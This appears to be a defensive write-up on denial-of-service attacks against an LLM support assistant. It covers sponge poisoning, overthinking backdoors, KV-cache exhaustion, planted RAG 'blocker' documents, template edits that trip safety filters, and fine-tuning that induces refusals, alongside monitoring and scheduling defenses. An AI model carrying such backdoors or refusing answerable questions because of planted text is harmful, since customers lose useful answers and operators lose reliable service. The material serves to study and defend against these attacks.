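An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't need to send requests that take a lot of computation. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) shows how to train a network so that it uses more energy on every input, including those from legitimate users. The attacker needs to control only a few of the updates to the model. This could happen if a company pays an outsider to train the model, or uses federated learning, in which many devices each train on their own data and send in their changes.

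Sponge poisoning exploits the same weakness as sponge images. It makes more of the network's internal values nonzero than in a normally trained model of the same kind, so specialized chips can skip less work. Cinà and colleagues found that the attack could cancel almost all of the chips' savings. The damage can't exceed the loss of those savings.

The extra energy a poisoned model uses raises the operator's electricity bill in a data center and drains the owner's battery on a phone. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) examines devices like phones and notes that the loss of accuracy from sponge poisoning can be too small to notice. An attacker may not need to be involved in training, because SkipSponge, a method mentioned in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, changes the weights of a finished model directly. A weights file with no malicious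 code can therefore still increase the model's energy use.

Training can also give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues developed a backdoor that causes overthinking. Anyone who knows the trigger could send the shop short messages that each set off long reasoning, while everyone else's messages would take the usual amount of computation.

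The shop's tests would probably miss this backdoor, because its test questions wouldn't contain the trigger. Sponge poisoning affects every answer and should be easier to measure, but only if the shop has an unaltered version of the model for comparison. Cinà and colleagues concluded that cleaning a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford. The shop would spend less by controlling who can change the training data and the weights, and by measuring the energy and tokens per answer before it puts a new version into service.

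## From one costly request to a slow service

A long answer uses up the shop's GPU time, but other customers notice only if it delays their own answers. That depends on how the model server divides the GPU among accepted requests. Current servers keep a long answer from holding up short ones as long as there is spare memory. Once the memory runs out, new customers wait in a queue and the server throws away work it has already done.

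### Sharing a GPU among many requests

The GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory to write one token. Handling one request at a time leaves most of its computing power idle. Servers therefore batch several requests and write one token for each in every pass, so one read of the weights serves the whole batch.

In static batching, the server starts a group of requests together and accepts no others until all have finished. Suppose four customers write to the support assistant at the same moment. Three get answers of 100 tokens and the fourth gets 4,000. If each pass takes 35 milliseconds, the three short answers are complete after 3.5 seconds, but a fifth customer has to wait 140 seconds for the batch to end.

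Continuous batching removes most of this delay. After each pass, the server removes finished requests and admits waiting ones, as Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. The fifth customer gets a place after 3.5 seconds. The long answer continues in one of the four places while the other three serve new customers.

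A long prompt can also hold up a batch, because a server that processes it in a single pass makes other users wait for their next token. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the server splits long prompts into chunks by default whenever possible. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per pass, it would spread a 30,000-token prompt over about 15 passes and continue generating the other answers in between.

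### How much text fits on one GPU

The requests in a batch also share the GPU's memory. For every token of every request in progress, the KV cache holds two sets of numbers, called keys and values. A request normally gives up its share of the cache only when it ends. The number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for keys and values. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer has several heads that look up information from earlier tokens in parallel. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. *vToken* (2026) gives this formula for models in which every head has its own keys and values. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the formula should use the number of sets (key-value heads) instead of the total number of heads.

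Qwen3-8B is a small open model that the shop could run itself. It has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The models that *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) built on the same design have a head dimension of 128. If Qwen3-8B does too, and each number takes two bytes, one token needs

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes.

Suppose the shop has a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory and lets the server use 90% of it, or 43.2 gigabytes. The model has 8.2 billion weights, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights take up 16.4 gigabytes. This leaves 26.8 gigabytes, enough for about 182,000 tokens. The real number is somewhat lower because the server also needs memory for its calculations.

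| Request | Tokens in memory at the end | Requests that fit at that length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question: 200 tokens in, 300 out | 500 | 363 |
| Long answer: 200 tokens in, 8,000 out | 8,200 | 22 |
| The longest text the model natively supports | 32,768 | 5 |

Newer models use less memory per token but accept much longer texts. Kwon and colleagues calculated about 800 kilobytes per token for OPT, an older model with 13 billion weights, more than five times as much as Qwen3-8B uses. But OPT could handle only 2,048 tokens, so its largest request took 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.8 gigabytes for Qwen3-8B.

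Earlier servers reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer as soon as they accepted a request. Most answers were shorter, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the memory set aside for the cache held tokens. They built vLLM, which allocates memory in small blocks as each answer grows. It completed two to four times as much work as the best earlier systems at the same response times.

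The drawback is that vLLM can accept more requests than will fit once their answers grow. If 100 customers each send a 200-token message, the server needs room for only 20,000 tokens at first. If every answer then grows to 8,000 tokens, the server needs room for 820,000, more than four times what the shop's GPU can hold.

### Long answers with memory to spare

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks that lengthen answers also slow the service for other customers. They ran Qwen3-8B with vLLM on one 48-gigabyte GPU, with up to 16 requests at a time. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, an earlier attack that makes a model repeat itself.

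Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, the total response time for other customers rose by only 3% to 5.7%. Their time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also describe the increase as from seven to eight seconds, which would be about 14%, so its exact size is uncertain. Either increase is far too small to count as a denial of service.

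They attribute this result to continuous batching. A hostile request keeps its place in the batch for longer, but short requests can still enter and leave the other places.

The test probably didn't fill the memory, though. By the estimate above, 16 requests would have to average more than 11,000 tokens each to do that. The result therefore shows that long answers do little harm to others while memory is available, but not what happens when it runs out.

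### When the memory is full

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which fills the KV cache with long answers and keeps it close to full. They explain the damage by three properties of the server:

- The more text the cache holds, the longer every pass takes.
- When the cache is full, the first waiting request that doesn't fit blocks all those behind it.
- Removing and later restoring a request takes far more work than writing the few tokens that forced it out.

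Passes slow down because the GPU reads the cache as well as the weights each time it writes a token. With Qwen3-8B, it reads about 16 gigabytes per pass when the cache is nearly empty and about 43 when it is full. If only memory reads took time, a full cache would make every answer take about 2.6 times as long, including the answer to a one-line question.

The queue blocks because vLLM normally takes requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. Suppose there is room for 1,000 tokens, and the customer at the front of the queue has pasted in 4,000 tokens of old emails. The next 20 customers have questions of 200 tokens each. Several would fit, but all 20 have to wait, even if the GPU has computing power to spare. Without this rule, short requests could keep overtaking the long one.

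Requests that are already running also need more memory as their answers grow. If none is free, vLLM evicts a request, usually the one it admitted most recently, and puts it at the front of the queue. An attacker's requests for long answers have often been running for some time, so the server may well evict a genuine customer's newer request instead.

By default, the current version of vLLM discards the evicted request's share of the cache. When there is room again, the server rebuilds that share from the prompt and any part of the answer already generated. An older version copied the data to the computer's main memory and back. vLLM's developers prefer rebuilding because it has less overhead in the current design.

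Rebuilding is another prefill, so it is much faster than generating the same text token by token. But part of the work grows with the square of the request's length, because the model must compare each token with every earlier one. A 500-token request needs about 125,000 comparisons in each attention head, and a 4,000-token request needs about 8 million. A few extra tokens elsewhere in the batch can force the server to do this work. The restored request then takes up memory again, which may cause another eviction.

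### How long customers waited

In the main experiments, simulated customers sent short requests at random times to three models, each served by vLLM on one GPU. The researchers ran Fill and Squeeze with ordinary prompts that ask for long answers, and also with prompts from ExtendAttack, an earlier attack. They compared it with three earlier attacks that sent their prompts at fixed intervals. The table gives the customers' average time to first token in seconds.

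| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Wang and colleagues report the slowdown in two ways. The first compares Fill and Squeeze, using ordinary prompts, against no attack. By this measure, Qwen3-8B slowed down 75 times, Gemma3-12B 742 times and the DeepSeek model 68 times. The second compares the new attack with earlier ones and gives a range of 20 to 280 times, which depends heavily on the earlier attack chosen. On Qwen3-8B, the strongest version made customers wait 20 times as long as LoopLLM did and about 300 times as long as Engorgio did.

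The table also weakens the paper's claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective. LoopLLM made customers of Qwen3-8B wait 12 times as long as usual. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack caused a longer delay than Fill and Squeeze did with ordinary prompts. The evictions help explain the differences. On Qwen3-8B, LoopLLM caused 1,104 evictions and Engorgio caused none, although Engorgio sent more than 15 times as many requests.

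On Qwen3-8B, with ordinary prompts, the average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of customers waited at least 400 seconds. They alone account for at least four of the 11 seconds, so a typical customer probably waited much less than the average. On Gemma3-12B, the average was 98 seconds and the slowest 1% waited at least 168 seconds, so the delay must have affected a much larger share of customers than on Qwen3-8B.

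Answers also arrived more slowly once they had started. The average time per token on Qwen3-8B rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds, so a 300-token answer would take 58 seconds instead of 10. At the prices Wang and colleagues assumed, the 180 hostile requests in that run cost the attacker $0.75.

With total traffic held constant, waiting times rose sharply only after about half the requests were hostile. In another test, the researchers sent an idle server only requests for short answers. These requests never filled the memory, caused no evictions and delayed nobody.

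Replacing vLLM with SGLang, another widely used model server, would not necessarily help. For each request it accepts, SGLang counts up to 4,096 tokens of future output against its memory limit. On the shop's GPU, about 44 requests with a high output limit could therefore stop it from accepting more while much of the memory was still empty. With Gemma3-12B on SGLang, customers waited an average of 267 seconds under LoopLLM and 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. The protection from continuous batching thus depends partly on how the server determines that its memory is full.

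### From one GPU to a large provider

These experiments used one small model on one GPU, which closely matches the shop's situation. They are weaker evidence about a large provider, which has far more memory and spreads its customers over many machines.

The memory available for requests grows faster than the number of GPUs, because the server can divide one copy of the weights among them. Eight of the shop's GPUs could hold about 2.2 million tokens of Qwen3-8B's cache, 12 times as many as one. When Wang and colleagues ran an attack of the same strength against eight GPUs, it no longer harmed other customers. It began to work again when more than about 80 ordinary users were active at once, because their requests took up much of the extra memory.

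The effect was also much smaller with realistic traffic. The researchers imitated the hourly pattern of a large set of chatbot logs and made half the requests hostile. The average time to first token was 136 milliseconds in a quiet period and 210 milliseconds at the busiest time, a difference few people would notice. The test had only about 115 conversations in its busiest hour, so delays could be longer on a popular service.

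A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, was barely affected. Customers waited 127 milliseconds during the attack and 144 milliseconds without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a maximum text length of 8,192 tokens and to the model's tendency to end its answers early, which together kept the cache from filling.

An unnamed industry partner let the researchers observe a commercial service running a much larger model, with 235 billion weights. They recorded two copies of the model on separate machines, each with eight GPUs. Under ordinary traffic, the cache was never more than 63% full. At the highest load, 56 out of nearly four million pieces of output took more than a second to arrive, so customers of a large service can occasionally notice when a server is busy. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't attack the service, so they couldn't measure how much an attacker could slow it down.

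A provider with 1,000 separate copies of the model would be harder to attack as a whole. If it distributed the 180 hostile requests evenly, most copies would receive none. Filling all 1,000 might take about 180,000 requests and cost $750, if the figures from the single-GPU test scaled linearly. A determined attacker could afford this, but would probably need many accounts, and the provider would be more likely to notice. An attack that filled only a few copies would affect only the customers whose requests went to those copies.

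How a provider manages its queue may matter as much as its size. Wang and colleagues expect that letting small requests go first, or sharing capacity fairly among customers, would prevent most of the blocking. Their results are for a server that handles requests strictly in order, so they don't apply directly to a provider that already uses either method.

### Floods and sudden popularity

An ordinary flood can make an AI service unavailable without reaching the model. If junk traffic fills the shop's network connection or overwhelms the chat application, customers can't log in and the GPU sits idle. The shop can defend against this with the same filters and spare capacity that other websites use. The size of the flood in gigabits per second is a poor measure of the load on the model, because the filters may stop all of the traffic before it reaches the model.

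A flood of genuine-looking messages can be much smaller. An ordinary request with 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens takes about 10.5 seconds at 35 milliseconds per output token. Its share of the cache grows from 200 to 500 tokens in that time, averaging 350. With room for 182,000 tokens, the shop's server can hold about 520 such requests at once, so it can accept at most about 49 new ones per second.

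Now suppose the shop switches to a reasoning model of the same size, and the average output rises to 3,000 tokens. Each request takes 105 seconds and holds an average of 1,700 tokens, so the server can accept only about one new request per second. Making the output ten times as long cuts the number of customers the server can handle by a factor of almost 50, because each request uses more memory and holds it for longer. The real limits are lower in both cases, since passes slow down as the cache fills.

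This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. If the shop tested the reasoning model with a few employees, it would see slower answers but no queue. On the first day of a sale, two customers a second would be enough to fill the memory.

Something similar may have happened to DeepSeek in January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 attracted enormous attention and its service suffered disruptions. DeepSeek blamed malicious attacks. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues instead write that the service ran out of capacity because traffic was heavy and the computing needed for R1's reasoning had been underestimated.

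The evidence for this explanation is weak, since the survey's only source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The explanation is still plausible, because a model that writes long reasoning can reduce a server's capacity far more than its owner expects. But it doesn't rule out an attack, and both explanations could be true. A service already close to its limit takes less effort to overload. In Wang and colleagues' test with realistic traffic, the attack cost $3.38 in the quiet period and $2.17 at the busiest time, because other users' requests had already filled part of the memory.

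Detailed traffic records could help distinguish a surge in popularity from an attack. A surge should bring many new accounts with varied questions, while an attack on the network should bring traffic that never becomes a request to the model. In an attack through the model itself, a small group of accounts may use a large share of the tokens, although an attacker with enough accounts could hide this.

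The shop can collect the same evidence for the support assistant. vLLM reports how many requests it has evicted, and a rising count is an early sign that memory is running short. Its developers suggest giving the server a larger share of the GPU's memory, adding GPUs, or handling fewer requests at once. Handling fewer requests prevents evictions but makes more customers wait. The count doesn't show which accounts are using the memory, so the shop also needs to record each account's token use to tell a busy sale from an attack.

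## A service that is running but gives no useful answers

A model server can have free memory and no queue while the support assistant it runs tells every customer that it can't help. Availability conventionally means that a service responds in time. An uptime monitor tests this by sending a request every minute or so and raising an alarm if it gets an error or waits too long. This works for an ordinary website, where a server that has lost its database usually returns an error. But a language model can reply "I don't have enough information" to every question, and the monitor will record each reply it gets as a success.

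A better measure for a model is the share of answerable questions that get a useful answer. If the assistant is online 99.9% of the time but answers only 70% of the questions its help articles cover, customers get a useful answer to those questions about 70% of the time.

### A planted document that blocks an answer

The support assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches its document store and gives the model the few documents closest in meaning to the question.

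*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) tests whether one planted document, called a blocker, can stop a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system from answering a particular question. The attacker can add and edit a document but can't see or change anyone else's. The attacker can also question the system and knows how the victim will word the question, but doesn't know which model the system uses. A website that collects customer reviews gives strangers roughly this access.

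Each blocker contains the question itself, so that the search finds it, and a string of tokens. A program chose these tokens by trial and error to bring the answer closer to a refusal, and they contain no instruction to the model. Making one blocker took about 5,000 test questions on average, so a limit on requests could interrupt the process.

The researchers tested six open models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, on 100 questions from each of two public collections. They counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before. The blocker was among the five documents given to the model more than 97% of the time. It blocked 28% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model and settings, even though most of the other documents were genuine. No blocker turned up in a search for a different question, so an attacker would need a separate document for each question.

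It is unclear whether larger models resist blockers better. Blockers made for one of the small models stopped at most 13% of answers from larger or commercial models, but also at most 19% from the other small models. Blockers made directly for commercial models stopped answers to three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one of ten on GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers call their results on larger models inconclusive. Newer models may also behave differently.

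### The support assistant under a green monitor

Suppose the shop adds customer reviews to the document store, and several reviewers complain that a kettle leaks. The manufacturer posts a review containing a blocker for the question "Does this kettle leak?" The assistant now answers that question by saying it doesn't have enough information. The table shows what the shop might measure on the days before and after the manufacturer's post.

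| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 100% | 100% |
| Requests that end in an error | 0 | 0 |
| Time to first token | 0.15 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Time to complete an answer about leaks | 10.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Refusals among all 1,000 questions | 50 | 69 |
| Refusals among the 20 questions about leaks | 1 | 20 |

An uptime monitor would record only the first four rows and would report no problem. One of those figures improves, because a 40-token refusal takes less time to generate than a 300-token answer. The overall refusal rate rises only from 5% to 6.9%, which could be chance. The attack is obvious only in the last row, which the shop would see only if it sorted its refusals by topic.

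Customers may not report the problem either. A refusal gives them no claim about the kettle to check, and they may assume that no reviewer has mentioned leaks.

### Defenses against planted documents

Shafran and colleagues' blockers were easy to detect because they read like gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, averaged 291 for the blockers and 16 for genuine documents. The researchers also tested defenses that don't require finding the blocker:

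- Rewording the question before the search cut the share of blocked questions to between 2% and 16%. Without any attack, rewording also cost the system 5% to 14% of its answers, though it gained some others.
- Giving the model ten documents instead of five reduced blocking from 66% to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another.
- SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to ignore instructions in data, left 5% to 20% of questions blocked. A similar method, StruQ, made blocking more common in eight of nine comparisons.

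A later attack avoids both gibberish and outright refusals. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted fluent documents claiming, for example, that sources conflict or that the answer depends on missing details. The model then hedges. In the shop's case, it might write a pleasant paragraph about how experiences with kettles vary, without mentioning the leaks. The researchers call this a soft failure.

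Another language model scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. On Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, between 80% and 98% of previously useful answers became soft failures, while at most 14% became refusals. Counting only refusals would miss most of the damage. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 91% on one set of questions, and supplying more documents didn't help. On financial questions, the planted documents had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so a filter for strange text would have removed genuine documents first.

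The comparison with older attacks is biased toward the new one, because the program that wrote its documents optimized the same score the researchers used to judge success. However, four graduate students also rated answers, and their ratings supported the automatic score. The main results come from small, older models. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that the attack also works on newer commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those tests were small.

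Removing documents that copy a customer's question is not enough. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) hid text meant to produce wrong answers among harmless passages, without copying the question. Defenses that group similar documents and discard suspicious ones reduced the attack's success, but they also made the system substantially less useful for questions that depend on retrieved documents, so such defenses can cause some of the harm they are supposed to prevent.

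A simpler option for questions about the shop's own policies is to search only articles written by its employees. This wouldn't help with the leaking kettle, because the answer is in the customers' reviews.

### Text that sets off a safety filter

A safety filter can also block useful answers. Many filters are separate models that label each request safe or unsafe. Most research on attacking them looks for harmful requests that get through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies the opposite error, the false positive, in which the filter rejects a harmless request.

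Their attacker changes the template, the standing text that an application adds to each user's message. A software flaw could let an outsider edit a configuration file, or someone could download a malicious template. The added text is often only about 30 to 40 characters long and need not look harmful. The researchers tested the attack on general questions, programming tasks, and problems in math, logic and reading. The ranges below cover different positions for the added text and, in the first row, different limits on its vocabulary.

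| Target | What the attacker could use | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a filter model | The model's weights | 82–99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its responses only | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Its responses only | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | Its responses only | 12–16% |

The GPT rows measure a chat model's own refusals, so they don't show how well a separate filter from the same company would resist the attack. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the first Llama Guard, so updating a filter can make this problem worse. The attack worked best on short messages, and most of the support assistant's customers write only a sentence or two.

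Altered text in the shop's template would affect customers whatever they asked, unlike a blocker. A planted review might have a similar effect if the filter reads retrieved documents together with the customer's message, but the experiments didn't cover this.

### Training data that makes a model worse for everyone

An attacker who can influence the training data can make the model itself less useful. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on a spam filter. Researchers put long runs of words from legitimate email into spam messages and added those messages to the training data. The filter then learned to reject more genuine mail. The researchers knew the training method and the data, which an outsider often would not.

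A simpler method is label flipping, which gives training examples the wrong labels. Suppose the shop trains a small model to sort messages by topic, using the majority label among similar past messages. If 100 past messages concern broken goods, an attacker has to mislabel 51 of them. Label flipping may therefore require a large share of the data, although five wrong labels would be enough for a topic with only nine examples.

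Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small data set, can need far fewer examples. Zhang, Xiong and Mao fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmless requests, each paired with a refusal. It then refused 57.4% of harmless test requests, while GPT-4o, fine-tuned the same way, refused 2.3%. They also used 20 examples to build a backdoor, which raised the refusal rate to 77.8% for GPT-3.5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, but only on requests containing a trigger sentence. In their introduction, they write that GPT-3.5's family of models can be made to refuse 78% of requests "universally", without mentioning that the requests must contain the trigger.

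The shop could create such training data by accident. If a blocker makes the assistant refuse questions about leaks and the shop later fine-tunes the model on logged conversations, the refusals become training examples. Removing the planted review would no longer be enough to stop the refusals.

Attackers can also add poisoned text to the much larger data sets used to train a model from scratch. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that third parties can do this at a practical scale, and suggests that it may be easier in languages with less text online. These findings do not show how much accuracy a model would lose.

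*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recommends measuring the loss by comparing the model with a similar one trained on clean data. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal this kind of poisoning because the drop is large. Backdoors are the exception because, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they preserve accuracy on clean inputs.

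One early defense excludes any training example that lowers the model's accuracy. Another trains several models and combines their predictions by vote. The shop could check a few thousand labeled messages this way, but nobody can check a large share of the web example by example.

### Is this denial of service?

These attacks seem to damage both integrity and availability, though one could object that they damage only integrity, because the assistant responds on time and the fault is in what it writes. In a presentation on NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev defined an integrity violation as causing incorrect output and an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. A false claim that there isn't enough information about leaks seems to meet both definitions.

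NIST's full taxonomy mostly supports the broader view of availability. Vassilev and colleagues count a "failure to generate helpful outputs" as an availability attack when hidden instructions in a document cause it. They also classify poisoning as an availability attack if it degrades a model's results generally, and as an integrity attack if it changes only a few chosen results. However, they list poisoned document stores and the hiding of information sources under integrity. The kettle blocker could therefore fit either category, because it prevents an answer by hiding what the reviews contain.

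It is useful to distinguish giving the customer no answer from giving her a wrong one. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a document that names the correct answer, denies it and argues for a false one. The attack's success depended strongly on the model. If such a document led the assistant to say that the kettle doesn't leak, that would clearly be an integrity failure, and the customer might buy the kettle. A refusal, like an outage, sends her elsewhere for the information.

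The shop can record the planted review in its threat model as the action and the missing answer as the consequence. Treating the consequence as a loss of availability helps because the people who respond to outages would then also get an alert when useful answers stop.

### Measures that would notice

The shop can add four measures to its uptime monitor:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
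|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for each topic | A blocked common question, or a model that refuses too much | Fluent answers with no content |
| Answer rate on a fixed test set | Lower accuracy, or new refusals of the test questions | Questions and wordings outside the set |
| Rate of filter hits | Text that sets off the filter | Refusals by the model itself |
| Usefulness scores for a sample of real answers | Soft failures | Rare topics, and mistakes by the scorer |

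The test questions have to pass through the same template, filter and document store as customers' messages. A test sent straight to the model server would bypass the places where two of these attacks occur. Asking 200 questions an hour, or 4,800 a day, would cost the shop $2.64 a day at the earlier example's price of $0.00055 per ordinary request.

The average score can hide a blocker, since one newly blocked question among 200 lowers it by only half a percentage point. The shop should compare each question's result with past results for the same question. It should also use customers' actual wording, because many blockers fail when the wording changes. The test set also needs requests that the assistant should refuse, such as one for another customer's address, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

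### Restoring service by loosening the filter

When a filter starts rejecting harmless requests, the quickest fix is to loosen it or turn it off. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 are harmful. The filter normally catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly rejects about 100 others. After an attacker alters the template, the filter rejects nearly everything. Turning it off restores service but lets all 50 harmful messages reach the model.

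Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two less drastic remedies. One alters the input at random before the filter reads it, and the other adds text designed to counteract the attack. Both reduced the attack's success, but on ordinary traffic the filters then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones. At those rates, the shop's filter would catch fewer than 15 of the 50 harmful messages and turn away about 1,000 harmless ones every day, even after the attack had ended.

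An attacker might even trigger false alarms so that the shop turns off the filter, then send the harmful request. The shop should therefore look for the added text first, since restoring a clean template fixes the problem without weakening the filter. If it has to turn the filter off in the meantime, it can suspend the refund tool and have employees handle refunds.

Preventing refusals by the model involves a similar trade-off. The shop could instruct the assistant always to answer, which might defeat some blockers. But when the help articles really don't cover a question, the assistant would have to guess, and it might again tell a customer that she has sixty days to return a kettle.

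## Limits on work and spending

Monitoring can alert the shop to an attack, but the shop also needs limits on how much work and money each customer can use. Many web services limit requests per minute, but for a language model the number of requests is a poor guide to the cost. Suppose the shop rents its model and allows each account 60 messages a minute. An account that uses the whole allowance produces 18,000 output tokens a minute if the answers are 300 tokens long, and 1.2 million if they are 20,000 tokens long. At $1.50 per million output tokens, an account that stays within the limit would cost the shop about $39 a day with the short answers and $2,592 a day with the long ones.

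A strict request limit doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues sent only ten of their resource-heavy prompts a minute to a small model on four older GPUs. The model's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. After about 80 prompts, the GPUs ran out of memory and many requests failed. The researchers ran the model with a general programming library instead of a dedicated model server such as vLLM, so the shop's server would probably last longer.

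Strict limits also waste capacity. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, replayed real chatbot traffic from 27 clients on one GPU. With a limit of five requests a minute per client, the server processed 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 without the limit. With a limit of 30, it processed 747, but heavy users again delayed everyone else.

A limit on simultaneous requests works better. At 35 milliseconds per token, a 20,000-token answer takes almost 12 minutes, so an account that requests 60 such answers a minute soon has 700 in progress. If the shop allows two at a time, the account can produce about 57 tokens a second, which costs at most $7.40 a day. Few customers would notice the limit, because most read one answer before asking the next question.

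### The order of the controls

The table lists eight further controls in the order in which a request to the support assistant meets them.

| Control | What it stops | What still passes | Genuine users it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Anonymous use | Anyone who opens an account | Visitors with a question before they buy |
| Input limit | Very long messages | Short messages that produce long answers | Customers who paste in a long email exchange |
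| Token quota | Heavy use by one account | Light use by many accounts | Business customers and families who share a login |
| Predicted-cost admission | Requests that look expensive | Requests that cost more than predicted | Customers with unusual questions |
| Fair scheduling | One account crowding out the others | Many accounts acting together | Heavy users at busy times |
| Output and reasoning caps | Answers that don't stop | Many answers just below the cap | Customers who need a long explanation |
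| Step limit for agents | Loops of tool calls | A single expensive step | Customers with several orders in one complaint |
| Spending cap | An unlimited bill | Spending before the cap takes effect | Everyone, once the assistant stops |

### Checks before the model starts

Authentication matters mainly because most of the later limits apply per account. If opening an account takes only an email address, an attacker can increase their total allowance by opening more accounts. The shop could give new accounts a small allowance and raise it after a first purchase.

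OWASP recommends rejecting inputs above a reasonable size. The shop should apply this limit to everything the model reads, since the application adds help articles and the earlier conversation to each message.

A token quota directly limits the amount of text. An account limited to 50,000 tokens a day can cost the shop at most 7.5 cents a day, even if all the tokens are output. An attacker would need 10,000 accounts to cost the shop $750 a day. An ordinary exchange uses about 500 tokens, so the quota allows roughly 100 exchanges a day, or fewer in long conversations.

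An application that enforces a token quota doesn't know the length of an answer in advance. Suppose an account has 1,000 tokens left and sends 50 requests at once. If the application checks only the tokens already used, all 50 pass, and together they could produce a million tokens. To prevent this, the application can reserve the maximum answer length for each request and return the unused tokens afterward. However, a customer near the end of the quota may then be unable to ask a question whose answer would have fit.

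Providers also limit token use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and Mistral AI's *Usage limits* adds a monthly limit on tokens. Mistral AI applies its limits to a whole workspace, so if the shop has no quotas of its own, one attacker can use up the shop's allowance and lock out all its other customers.

A server can predict how much work a request will take, instead of reserving the maximum, and delay or reject the request if the prediction is too high. Sheng and colleagues tried a simple predictor that averaged the lengths of a client's last five answers. An attacker could mislead it by asking five questions with short answers before each one that needs a long answer. In tests of fairness between clients, not resistance to attack, the predictor reduced the largest gap in service by less than 1%. Even perfect predictions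 reduced it by only 11%. Prediction may help the shop plan its capacity, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

### Sharing the server fairly

When a server handles requests first come, first served, the customer who sends the most work gets the most service. Sheng and colleagues designed an alternative, the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a total for each customer, adding one point for every input token and two for every output token. Whenever the server has room, it takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest total.

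Suppose an attacker and an ordinary customer both always have requests queued and start with equal point totals. At one point per input token and two per output token, the attacker's 200-token message and 20,000-token answer add 40,200 points, while a customer's exchange with 200 tokens in and 300 out adds 800. The customer can therefore get about 50 answers before the attacker's next request has priority.

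A customer who has been away could return with a very low total and take over the server. The scheduler prevents this by raising that customer's total to the lowest total among the customers already waiting, so nobody can save up unused service.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two customers who always have requests waiting never exceeds

2 × max(*w*ₚ × *L*, *w*_q × *M*).

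Here *w*ₚ and *w*_q are the points per input and output token, *L* is the longest permitted input, and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory at once. On the shop's GPU, which has room for about 182,000 tokens, the limit is 728,000 points, or about 910 ordinary exchanges. The guarantee is loose over a few minutes, but the limit on the gap doesn't grow however long the attack lasts.

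In one experiment, a client used less than half of the server's capacity while another client steadily increased its traffic past half of capacity. The first client's response time hardly changed. Unlike a request limit, the method leaves no capacity idle, because a heavy user can use whatever the others don't need.

The method has several weaknesses against an attacker, who can get 100 shares by opening 100 accounts. The scheduler also never interrupts an answer, so long answers hold memory until they finish. Like vLLM's normal queue, it stops at the first request that doesn't fit, which blocks the requests behind it. Wang and colleagues expected fair sharing to prevent most of this blocking, but the published algorithm only changes which request is at the front.

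Li and colleagues tested a stricter version that interrupts each answer after a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, and sends it to the back of the queue. It protected a 70-billion-parameter model from a single attacking user. Long answers to genuine math and planning questions suffered because the server kept interrupting them too. The researchers warn that several attackers could still fill the queue.

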